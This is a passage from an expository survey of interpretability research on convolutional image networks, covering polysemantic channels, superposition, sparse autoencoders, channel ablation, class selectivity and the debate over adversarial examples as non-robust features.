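A score above 50% on the MIS is too low a standard for calling a channel interpretable, because an untrained network also exceeds it on average. Nearly every channel in GoogLeNet would meet it, since even the 42 lowest-scoring units in the prediction experiment averaged 0.63. The 42 lowest-scoring units in ResNet-50 averaged 0.59, about what people achieved on that network with uninformative examples, so most of those units probably shouldn't count as interpretable.

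The networks differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. The labelled-concept figure, unlike the forced-choice figure, depends on the list of concepts. A channel can count towards the forced-choice figure just because its strongest and weakest images have different colours.

The drop to 15% is too large for the choice of network to explain. The last row depends on whether a channel keeps responding to the same subject as its activation falls, while all the other rows depend on its strongest responses or its two extremes. The harder forced-choice test also suggests that this difference matters, since people who did well at the extremes did much worse at the 99th percentile.

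## Channels that respond to unrelated things, and features spread over several channels

Channel 55 of mixed4e, a late module of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such channels *polysemantic*. They are a serious obstacle to reading a network's weights. If a channel with five unrelated meanings feeds into another channel with five, the weights between them could connect any of 25 pairs of meanings, and no one can examine the pairs separately.

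The two remedies are to train networks that don't mix features and to look for features in combinations of an existing network's channels.

### Why a network might mix cars with dogs

The car channel in mixed4c responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next module spreads this channel's signal over several channels that respond to dogs.

The network separates cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixture isn't simply a failure to distinguish them. Olah and colleagues call this mixing *superposition* and suggest that it frees channels for more important tasks. It does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together, because a later layer can then determine which is present from the pattern across channels.

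Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe. The channels d + c and d − c from the earlier example are polysemantic because both involve dogs and cars, but they store only two features in two channels, so adding or subtracting them recovers each feature exactly. In superposition there are more features than channels, so no such calculation can give every feature its own channel.

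A feature can also involve several channels without any of them being polysemantic. If one channel responds to red and another to circles, a red circle activates both, and each channel still has one clear meaning. In a note, the AI company Anthropic calls this "composition" and argues that researchers have used the word "distributed" for both composition and superposition, although the two are in tension.

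### Three features in two channels

Suppose a layer has two channels and has to store three features. Feature A produces the activations (1, 0), B produces (0, 1) and C produces (0.7, 0.7). Channel 1 is polysemantic because it responds to A and, less strongly, to C. If A is "dog" and C is "car", the photographs that activate channel 1 most strongly will all show dogs, and someone who looks only at those won't notice that the channel also responds to cars.

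The next layer can recover the features with three filters:

A: ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

B: ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

C: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Features present | Activations | Readout for A | Readout for B | Readout for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A and C | (1.7, 0.7) | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The layer reads each feature correctly when it appears alone. When A and B appear together, however, their readouts cancel and only C registers, although it is absent. The bias of −1 also makes the readout for C sensitive to strength. C at half strength gives (0.35, 0.35), which is too weak to register, and A at double strength gives (2, 0), which registers as both A and C.

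Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often A and B appear together. If the features occur independently, the layer loses A in 1% of the cases where A occurs when B is present 1% of the time, and in 30% of them when B is present 30% of the time. The alternative is to leave out one feature and miss it every time, so superposition is most useful for rare features, and even more useful if they occur together less often than chance would predict.

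Features interfere with one another much less when a layer has more channels. In two dimensions, a third direction has to lie close to at least one of the others, and the cosine between A and C is 0.7 (0 would mean a right angle). A layer with 512 channels has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for an enormous number that are almost at right angles. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, so one feature barely disturbs the readout of another. But the disturbances add up, and if 100 other features were present at full strength, their combined effect would typically be about √100 × 0.04, or 0.4. Even in a wide layer, most features therefore have to be absent most of the time to keep interference low.

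### Are single channels special?

If features are directions, it isn't obvious why anyone should start with single channels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues concluded in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that single channels were no more meaningful than random combinations of channels. Their evidence, as Fong and Vedaldi summarise it in *Net2Vec* (2018), was that the image patches that most strongly activate random combinations also have a coherent meaning.

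Bau and colleagues took this as their default hypothesis and tested it with the rotation described earlier. If most directions in a layer match some concept, a random rotation should change which concepts match but not how many. If training lines concepts up with the channels, the number should fall. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of matching concepts fell by 80%, although the rotated layer held the same information. When they applied the rotation in small steps, the number decreased as the rotation grew.

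The two results are compatible because one test is stricter than the other. People who look at a few top images only need to find something the images have in common. Networks tend to place similar images close together, so the images furthest along almost any direction will often share something, as the sentences did in BERT. Network Dissection is stricter because a channel's mask has to overlap one labelled concept over the whole dataset.

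A small calculation shows how mixing lowers this overlap. Suppose a direction responds equally to n separate concepts, each covering M pixels, and its mask also covers M pixels, split evenly among them. It shares M/n pixels with each concept, so the IoU is

(M/n) / (2M − M/n) = 1/(2n − 1)

With one concept the IoU is 1, with two it is 0.33, and with 13 it is 0.04, which is no longer enough for a label. The top ten images for the 13-concept direction could still all show dogs if dogs happened to produce its highest values. (A real rotation mixes the channels unevenly, and real channels start well below an IoU of 1, so fewer concepts would be enough to lose the label.)

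Training probably favours single channels over arbitrary mixtures of them because the ReLU acts on each channel separately. It can remove weak, unwanted activations along a channel but not along such a mixture. *Convergent Learning* (2015) provides independent evidence that some channels are more than an accident of one training run. It matched the units of separately trained networks and found that some had a close counterpart in the other network, while others could be predicted only from a small group of units. It concluded that the first two layers contain both features that belong to one unit and features spread over a few.

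The rotation test therefore shows that channels are much better than random directions, at least in this layer of this network. It doesn't show that they are the best directions available, because a random rotation is very unlikely to find better ones even if they exist. It also reveals little about how many features each channel carries, since a channel can match one concept well enough to get its label and still respond to several others.

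### Combinations chosen to match a concept

Fong and Vedaldi set out to find better directions. They first argued that at least some concepts must be spread over several channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network may need to interpret a scene.

For each concept, their method learns one weight per channel. It first turns each channel on or off at every position, using the same top 0.5% threshold as Network Dissection. It then adds up the weights of the channels that are on and predicts the concept with

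σ(Σ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ])

where Aₖ is the activation of channel k, Tₖ is its threshold, and the bracket is 1 if the channel is on and 0 otherwise. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and the method marks a position if the probability is above one half. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a snout channel, 1 for a fur channel and −2 for a cat channel. Fur and a snout give a sum of 3, which marks the position. Fur, a snout and a cat's face give 1, and fur with a cat's face gives −1, which doesn't.

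They trained these weights on part of Broden and tested them on the rest, mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. A second version of the method uses each channel's average activation to predict whether an image contains the concept at all. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single channel.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
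|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Say whether it is in the image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A single channel is a combination with all other weights at zero, so a perfectly trained combination would never do worse than a single channel on its training images. The failures mostly came from concepts with few examples, for which the weights overfitted, and from very small objects. Of the 133 conv5 failures on the second task, 103 involved concepts that appeared in at most 20 training images.

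The size of the gains is better evidence that concepts are spread over several channels. Even for colours, combinations did up to four times as well as single channels. To find out how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights and trained again. Outlining concepts worked best with about 8 of conv5's 256 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

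The single-channel labels are still useful. From conv3 onwards, a channel's IoU with a concept was significantly correlated with its weight in the combination for about 80% of concepts. A good dog channel usually gets a large weight for "dog", and the other channels fill in what it misses. In many photographs of dogs, the best single dog channel marked no part of the dog correctly, often because its activation never reached the threshold, whereas the combination's outlines were informative even for most of its weaker examples.

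The same channel can also serve several concepts. Channel 66 in conv5 was the best single channel for sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responds to the torsos of farm animals. Those torsos are similar, so the channel isn't responding to unrelated things. Counting the channels that serve several labels would therefore overestimate how many have unrelated meanings.

These results also change how to interpret networks trained without human labels, in which Network Dissection found few object detectors. Combining channels improved the results by a factor of 5 to 6 in those networks, compared with 2 to 4 in networks trained on labels. Some of the objects that seemed to be missing were probably represented across more channels.

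A combination of channels that predicts a concept shows only that the layer contains information about that concept. The combination's weights were fitted to the concept labels, and the network's later layers may combine the channels differently.

### Writing and reading directions

In the toy case, feature A adds (1, 0) to the activations, but the filter that detects it uses the weights (1, −1). The second weight cancels C. Describing A with a single direction would therefore leave out either what A adds to the activations or the weights that detect it.

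*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) builds its method around this difference. The encoding direction is the one along which the network adds a concept to the activations, and the decoding direction is the one used to read the concept out and locate it in the image. To see how the concept affects the class scores, one moves the activations along the encoding direction and runs the rest of the network. Moving them along (1, −1) instead would strengthen A but also weaken B, so the experiment would no longer test A alone.

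Their method finds the directions without concept labels. It groups activations with similar directions, favours solutions in which each position belongs to only a few groups, and uses the weights of the later layers to guide the search towards concepts that influence the prediction. Network Dissection then names the directions. They often scored substantially better on measures of interpretability than those found by two older methods: *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF), which splits the activations into parts that can only be added, not subtracted.

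### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Net2Vec can find a concept only if someone has labelled it, whereas a sparse autoencoder works from the activations alone. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to neuroscience. In the 1990s, researchers broke natural images down into sparse combinations of basic patterns and found that the patterns resembled what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a layer's activations in the same way.

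Let h be the activations of all channels at one position, such as 512 numbers. The autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + c

where E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. The list z has one entry for each item in the dictionary, usually several times as many as there are channels. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one item, and ĥ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild h. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

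‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

which is the usual objective for vision models, as given in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025). The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called the *L1 penalty*, grows with the total activation of the dictionary items, and λ sets its weight. The original network stays frozen throughout. Researchers usually also fix the length of each column of D, because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink every z, enlarge D to compensate and avoid the penalty.

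In the toy case, the activations are (0.7, 0.7) when C is present. A dictionary that contains A, B and C can rebuild them exactly as 1 × C, with a total of 1, or as 0.7 × A + 0.7 × B, with a total of 1.4. The correct reconstruction, 1 × C, has the lower penalty.

The same preference for a smaller total causes an error when A and B are both present. The correct answer, A + B, has a total of 2, but 1.43 × C rebuilds the same activations with a total of 1.43, so the autoencoder gives the wrong answer, as the network's own readout did. It cannot detect that two features were present if a single feature rebuilds the activations with a smaller total.

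The penalty also makes correct activations too small. For a single item with a true strength of a, the objective is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and any strength below 0.1 becomes 0. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) lists this shrinkage as one of two known drawbacks, along with some items no longer activating at all. The *top-k* variant avoids the penalty by keeping only the k largest entries of z for each input and setting the rest to zero, but it requires choosing k.

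### New features in InceptionV1

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. Each dictionary had two to eight times as many items as its layer had channels, λ varied by layer, and training used a total of 5 billion activation vectors.

The curve detectors of mixed3b were a good test because researchers already knew a lot about them, including the gaps in the orientations they cover. Gorton repeated the test with computer-drawn curves. Some dictionary items closely matched the known channels, while others responded to orientations that no single channel covered. At least some of the gaps therefore came from looking only at single channels, when the network represented those curves with combinations of channels.

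Other items separated things that a channel had mixed. Channel 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur, both in the same orientation. In an earlier layer, one item is a clear detector for gradual changes in brightness. An earlier attempt to classify the channel that contributes most to this item had failed. That channel also contributes to items for colour contrast and for complex edge patterns.

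Channel 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. An autoencoder split it into two single-curve features, as expected, but also produced a third feature that responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected this was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. In these, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, and those of the two single-curve features rose.

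This fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it. If raising λ always favoured the correct answer, the shrinking item would be the false one, but the toy case shows that the penalty can also favour a wrong answer. It would help to know how often the two curves appear together in photographs, and whether later layers use the double-curve response. Gorton presents these results as examples from an early report, not a systematic survey.

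### Features that cross the branches of a module

To save computing time, Gorton trained autoencoders on only one of the parallel branches in mixed3a and one in mixed3b, assuming that a feature would mostly stay in the branch with the filter size that suited it best. Later experiments on all of mixed3b showed that this was often wrong. The most concentrated features, many of them curve detectors, had about 80% of their positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch. Others had almost none there, and many were probably spread over several branches. The features found in one branch are still valid, but an autoencoder trained on that branch can't separate features that overlap in the others.

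Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, therefore trained top-k sparse autoencoders on whole modules, from mixed4a to mixed4e, with k = 32 and a dictionary 16 times as large as the layer. In mixed4a, the features concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch responded to complex shapes. In the later modules, the features concentrated in that branch responded mostly to animals. Those in mixed4b responded to particular poses and positions, and those in mixed4d and mixed4e to particular species. Colour features in mixed4d had a large share of their weight in the 1 × 1 branch.

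He also traced one connection through three modules. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which affects features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The pattern resembles the left and right dog-head pathways that Olah and colleagues found among single channels.

However, the evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. The animal-face feature in mixed4c counts as specialised because about 40% of its norm lies in the 5 × 5 branch, which has 64 of the module's 512 channels. If this is the Euclidean norm, a feature spread evenly over all the channels would already have √(64/512), or about 35%, of its norm there. Bozoukov also gives selected examples rather than a full survey.

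### When the autoencoder gives the wrong answer

Features that appear together also cause errors outside the toy case. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse autoencoder is guaranteed to recover the true features only if they are so sparse that two of them almost never occur at once.

In one of their examples, the first of three features has its own dimension, and the other two share a second dimension, pointing in opposite directions. If the features have strengths of 0.5, 1 and 0.8, the activations are 0.5 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The best autoencoder then gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, actually the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent. The penalty doesn't cause this error, since their analysis leaves it out. The error concerns activations from before the ReLU, because the ReLU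 removes negative values and opposite directions therefore can't share a channel after it.

In an experiment with 200 artificial features packed into 20 dimensions, the dictionary items became clearly purer as the features became rarer. Cui and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which gives more weight to reconstructing the dimensions that are already fairly pure. When they tried it on a ResNet-18, more of the photographs that activated an item most strongly came from the same class. But the remedy requires a measure of purity, and choosing one is itself a problem.

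The sparsity setting can change the result as much as the method does. Jacquier and colleagues measured the similarity between images that strongly activate the same item. The table shows the average similarity for two vision transformers on ImageNet, with a standard top-k autoencoder.

| Items kept (k) | Image similarity, transformer trained on labels | Reconstruction, same model | Image similarity, SigLIP2 |
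|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 128 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

For the first model, quadrupling k improved the reconstruction score slightly (1 is perfect) but more than halved the similarity. For SigLIP2, the similarity hardly changed. Reporting only one value of k could therefore make the same network look interpretable or not, depending on the value chosen, and nobody knows in advance which networks are sensitive to it. These models are transformers, but researchers have to choose k for convolutional networks too.

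### Do combinations help in general?

Well-chosen examples can't show whether dictionary items are clearer than channels on average. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues applied their automatic score to sparse autoencoders on vision models and found no systematic gain, which is a good reason not to generalise from the curve detectors. But the score compares only the images at the two extremes of an item's range, which people can often tell apart by elimination, so an improvement in the middle of the range might not change the score.

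Other common automatic measures, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, are poor evidence that people will understand the items in a dictionary. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model read captions of image patches, write an explanation of a dictionary item and then predict the item's activation on patches from other images. They scored each item by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and checked this score in a user study. The common measures correlated neither with this score nor with one another. The study used vision transformers, but these measures don't take human understanding into account in convolutional networks either.

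The best evidence for convolutional networks comes from an experiment with 481 people. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran the forced-choice test on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, showing participants either single channels or combinations of channels. They computed the combinations with NMF instead of sparse autoencoders, partly because NMF's directions can't be negative and so fit activations after a ReLU.

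For each of 80 channels per network, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most strongly and used NMF to break the whole layer's activations into ten combinations of channels. They kept the combination that was most often the strongest on those photographs as the channel's counterpart. The class scores were at least as sensitive to the counterparts as to the channels.

The second and third experiments also made it harder to answer by elimination, because the weak examples came from the same or related categories as the strong ones.

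| Experiment | Single channels | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The combinations scored higher than the channels in every comparison, and on ResNet-50 the gap was wider with matched categories. Assuming participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 52% of trials for ResNet-50's channels and 70% for its combinations, compared with 54% and 63% for VGG-16. The combinations also became clearer in deeper layers, while the channels showed no reliable trend.

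This is good evidence that both networks have directions clearer than single channels, but it is less clear how much of a layer those directions explain. Each combination came from photographs that already activated a particular channel, and only one of ten was kept, chosen for how often it dominated. Breaking down a layer's activations over all photographs might give less clear directions. Colin and colleagues also say that matching the categories only partly removed the shortcut.

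ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were about equally interpretable when judged by single channels, but ResNet-50 was ahead when judged by combinations of channels. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 has more superposition, so judging it by single channels understates how interpretable its features are. To test this, they measured how close each combination comes to being a single channel, on a scale where the toy case's A would score 1 and C would score 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. More superposition would lower the score, but so would features that are merely rotated away from the channels, like d + c and d − c.

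## Whether networks rely on the features people can name

A channel can match a concept well and still contribute little to the network's output. This is easiest to check in the last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet-50, because the class scores are computed from that layer's feature maps by a short calculation.

### From feature maps to a class score

ResNet-50 averages each of its final maps and adds up the averages, using a different set of weights for each class. Leaving out the bias, the score for class c is

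S(c) = Σ w(c, k) · mean(Aₖ)

where Aₖ is the map of channel k and w(c, k) is that channel's weight for the class. Adding first and averaging afterwards gives the same result, so the score is also the mean of the grid

M(c) = Σ w(c, k) · Aₖ

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) calls this grid a *class activation map*. It shows how much each position raises or lowers the score.

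Suppose a layer has one channel for wheels and one for fur, each with a 2 × 2 map. The class "car" has weights of 2 for wheels and −1 for fur, and the class "dog" has weights of −1 for wheels and 3 for fur.

| Position | Wheel channel | Fur channel | Map for "car" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
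| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The means in the last two columns are the class scores, so the network predicts "dog". Without the fur channel, the scores would be 2 for "car" and −1 for "dog", and the network would predict "car".

AlexNet and VGG-16 end with fully connected layers instead, so Zhou and colleagues replaced these with averaging and retrained the networks. For VGG, the share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. To locate an object, they drew a box around the largest connected area where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. With five predictions per image, a modified GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on hand-drawn boxes.

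The maps therefore highlight roughly the right places, but they don't show what the channels detected there. For "hen", the map highlights the bird's head. The channels could have detected the head itself, the texture of its feathers or a pattern that people can't see.

Channels in earlier layers have no single weight for each class, because their outputs pass through more filters and ReLUs. Researchers usually study these channels by *ablation*, setting a channel to zero and measuring how much the network's performance drops.

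### Removing the most selective channels

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether the channels that respond mainly to one class are the ones that matter most. They defined a channel's *class selectivity* as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the channel's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. A channel that averages 6 for bedrooms and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The value is 0 if all classes activate the channel equally and 1 if only one class activates it at all.

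In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing a highly selective channel did no more damage than removing any other. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, removing more selective channels did less damage (selectivity and damage had a correlation of −0.43), mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units might even harm the network. They measured selectivity only for classes, and warned that the result might not hold for features.

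*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) offers a partial explanation. In the networks tested, deeper units tended to be more selective, but removing them did less damage. Suppose two first-layer units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 percentage points respectively. Two second-layer units have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective unit matters more, but when the layers are pooled, more selective units seem to matter less.

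When Amjad and colleagues removed many units from one layer at a time, the more selective units generally mattered more. However, their networks were fully connected, and the pattern was less clear with batch normalisation. Morcos and colleagues used convolutional networks with batch normalisation. They also looked at each layer separately and found no relationship between selectivity and importance in the later layers, so mixing layers can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ.

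### Losses that overall accuracy hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one channel barely affects overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on Places, one channel in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

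More than half of the channels in this layer caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class when removed. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, since some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random directions, which they removed by rotating the activations, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating back. The worst losses were smaller than those from removing single channels, so chance can't explain all of the loss.

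They also tried to predict which class removing a channel would harm most. They trained a simple classifier on three networks, using each channel's IoU with every labelled concept as input. On two further networks, it picked the right class for 38.7% of the channels, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Class selectivity predicted the class about as well (38.1%). This is good evidence that concept labels describe more than the images that activate a channel most strongly, because what a channel detects helps to predict what the network uses it for.

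### The channels behind one class

Bau and colleagues measured how many channels a single class depends on in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. That layer has 512 channels. For each class, they ranked the channels by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell that class from all others. They used training photographs for the ranking and different photographs to measure the effects of removing channels.

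| Channels removed | "Ski resort" or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing gives 50% in the first column of results and 0.27% in the second. The four most important channels detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other classes showed the same pattern. On average, removing the 20 most important channels reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

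A class could depend on 20 channels that nobody can describe, so this concentration alone is weak evidence that networks rely on nameable features. For each channel, Bau and colleagues counted the classes that had it among their four most important channels. Channels that were important to more classes matched concepts better than those important to one class or none.

A likely reason is that detectors for things like snow or trees help the network recognise many scenes. But part of the relationship may come from how IoU is computed. Common objects appear in many kinds of scene, and the fixed threshold makes it hard for a detector of something very rare to score highly.

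### Why removing one channel can mislead

Networks often have spare channels. Suppose two channels each add 3 to the score for "dog", and the runner-up class has a score of 2. Removing either channel leaves "dog" ahead by 3 to 2, so each looks unimportant, but removing both changes the answer.

Amjad and colleagues found that, in a layer with 500 units, about 100 of the most informative units were enough for full accuracy, but they had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none. Units in the last group may be useless, or other units may be able to replace them.

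Removing channels in groups avoids part of the problem. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five channels that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40 points, while removing the same number of random channels had a negligible effect.

Ablation cannot show whether a network has to learn a certain kind of channel, because the rest of the network has already adapted to having it. To test that, researchers have to change how the network is trained.

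### Training without class-selective channels

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, did this by adding a term to the error that training reduces:

classification error − α · (mean class selectivity)

A negative α suppresses selectivity and a positive α encourages it. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as it was originally, and below 0.10 it was worse. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level.

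Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting. At the strongest, the ResNet-18 was right only about 25% of the time.

A network could preserve selectivity by spreading it over combinations of channels, which the penalty doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum fell too. It hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, however, so networks may still need class-selective directions close to the output.

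If selective channels are largely unnecessary, it is odd that ordinary training produces them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity while training ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

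Ranadive and colleagues suppressed class selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different points in training. Networks did much worse if the suppression began at the start of training, but almost as well as usual if it began after just one epoch. Selective channels in these layers may therefore be left over from an early stage when the network needed them. The researchers suggest that the layers initially work together almost like a single linear layer, so later layers can use class information from earlier ones as a shortcut. They don't know why this stage matters for the final result.

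Throughout training, removing selective channels from the last group of layers did more damage than removing random ones. This fits the experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Bau and colleagues, which found strong effects on single classes in late layers.

### Class selectivity is not meaning

A channel can have a clear meaning but low class selectivity. Suppose a perfect tree detector averages 5 in half of the 365 scene classes and 0 in the rest. Its mean over all classes except the top one is about 2.5, so its selectivity is (5 − 2.5)/(5 + 2.5), or about 0.33. A curve detector would score even lower, because curves appear in photographs of almost everything. A channel could also have a selectivity of 1 because it responds to a pattern that appears in only one class and that nobody can describe.

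The training experiments therefore show that networks can do without most of their class selectivity, but they do not show that networks can do without detectors for trees or curves. Suppressing class selectivity might even favour such detectors, since they are useful for many classes.

There is less direct evidence about features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, which found that removing channels strongly tuned to edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing weakly tuned ones. Amjad and colleagues add that this held in the early layers, while removing channels from deeper layers had little overall effect. Orientation is easy to describe and belongs to no particular class, so the finding supports the view that networks use at least some simple features people can name.

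*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also by Leavitt and Morcos (2020), describes a stricter test. If a network relies on its curve channels, removing them should reduce accuracy on images with round objects, and removing channels that detect curves better should reduce it more. If the network relies more on combinations of channels, removing a combination that represents curves should reduce accuracy more than removing single channels.

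Zhou and colleagues did something close to the first half of this test with their bed channel. For the second half, they compared channels only with random directions, which are a weak baseline. The combinations of channels that Colin and colleagues found clearer than single channels affected the class scores at least as much, so ablating one channel at a time probably misses some of the features that people can name and networks use.

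### Useful patterns that people can't see

An *adversarial example* is an image changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the changes often affect patterns that help to classify images, whereas many researchers had regarded such errors as flaws in the network.

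For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to agree with the label. The feature is *robust* if this average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to each image. If the average is 0.3 but changes too small to see can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, the feature is useful but not robust.

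To test whether networks can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the photograph very slightly, so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the changed photograph "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

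They chose the wrong class either at random or by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a "cat". The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned only from what people can see would learn to call dogs "cats" and get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
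| Changed photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. The new networks had therefore learned something from the invisible changes that also works on unchanged photographs.

Different networks seem to learn similar patterns of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images changed to fool a ResNet-50. They also trained each design in the ordinary way and tested it on adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from the changed images were also fooled most often in this test.

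*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) objected that the small changes might contain traces of robust features. A linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the set with random labels, so part of the 63.3% may come from such traces. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which seems to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet.) When the labels followed the fixed rule, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the objection weakens only the first experiment.

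*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. Nakkiran changed images to fool one network while ten others still classified them correctly. These images fooled the intended network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained one only 1.7% of the time, while images made by the usual method fooled the new network 82.5% of the time. A network trained on his images with the wrong labels classified only 2.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 33.2% for one trained on images made by the usual method.

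Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their argument requires only that some do, and Nakkiran's results with the usual method support that. Nakkiran also criticised their definition of a non-robust feature as so broad that every dataset contains such features. This is a fair objection to the theory, but the accuracies in the table don't depend on that definition.

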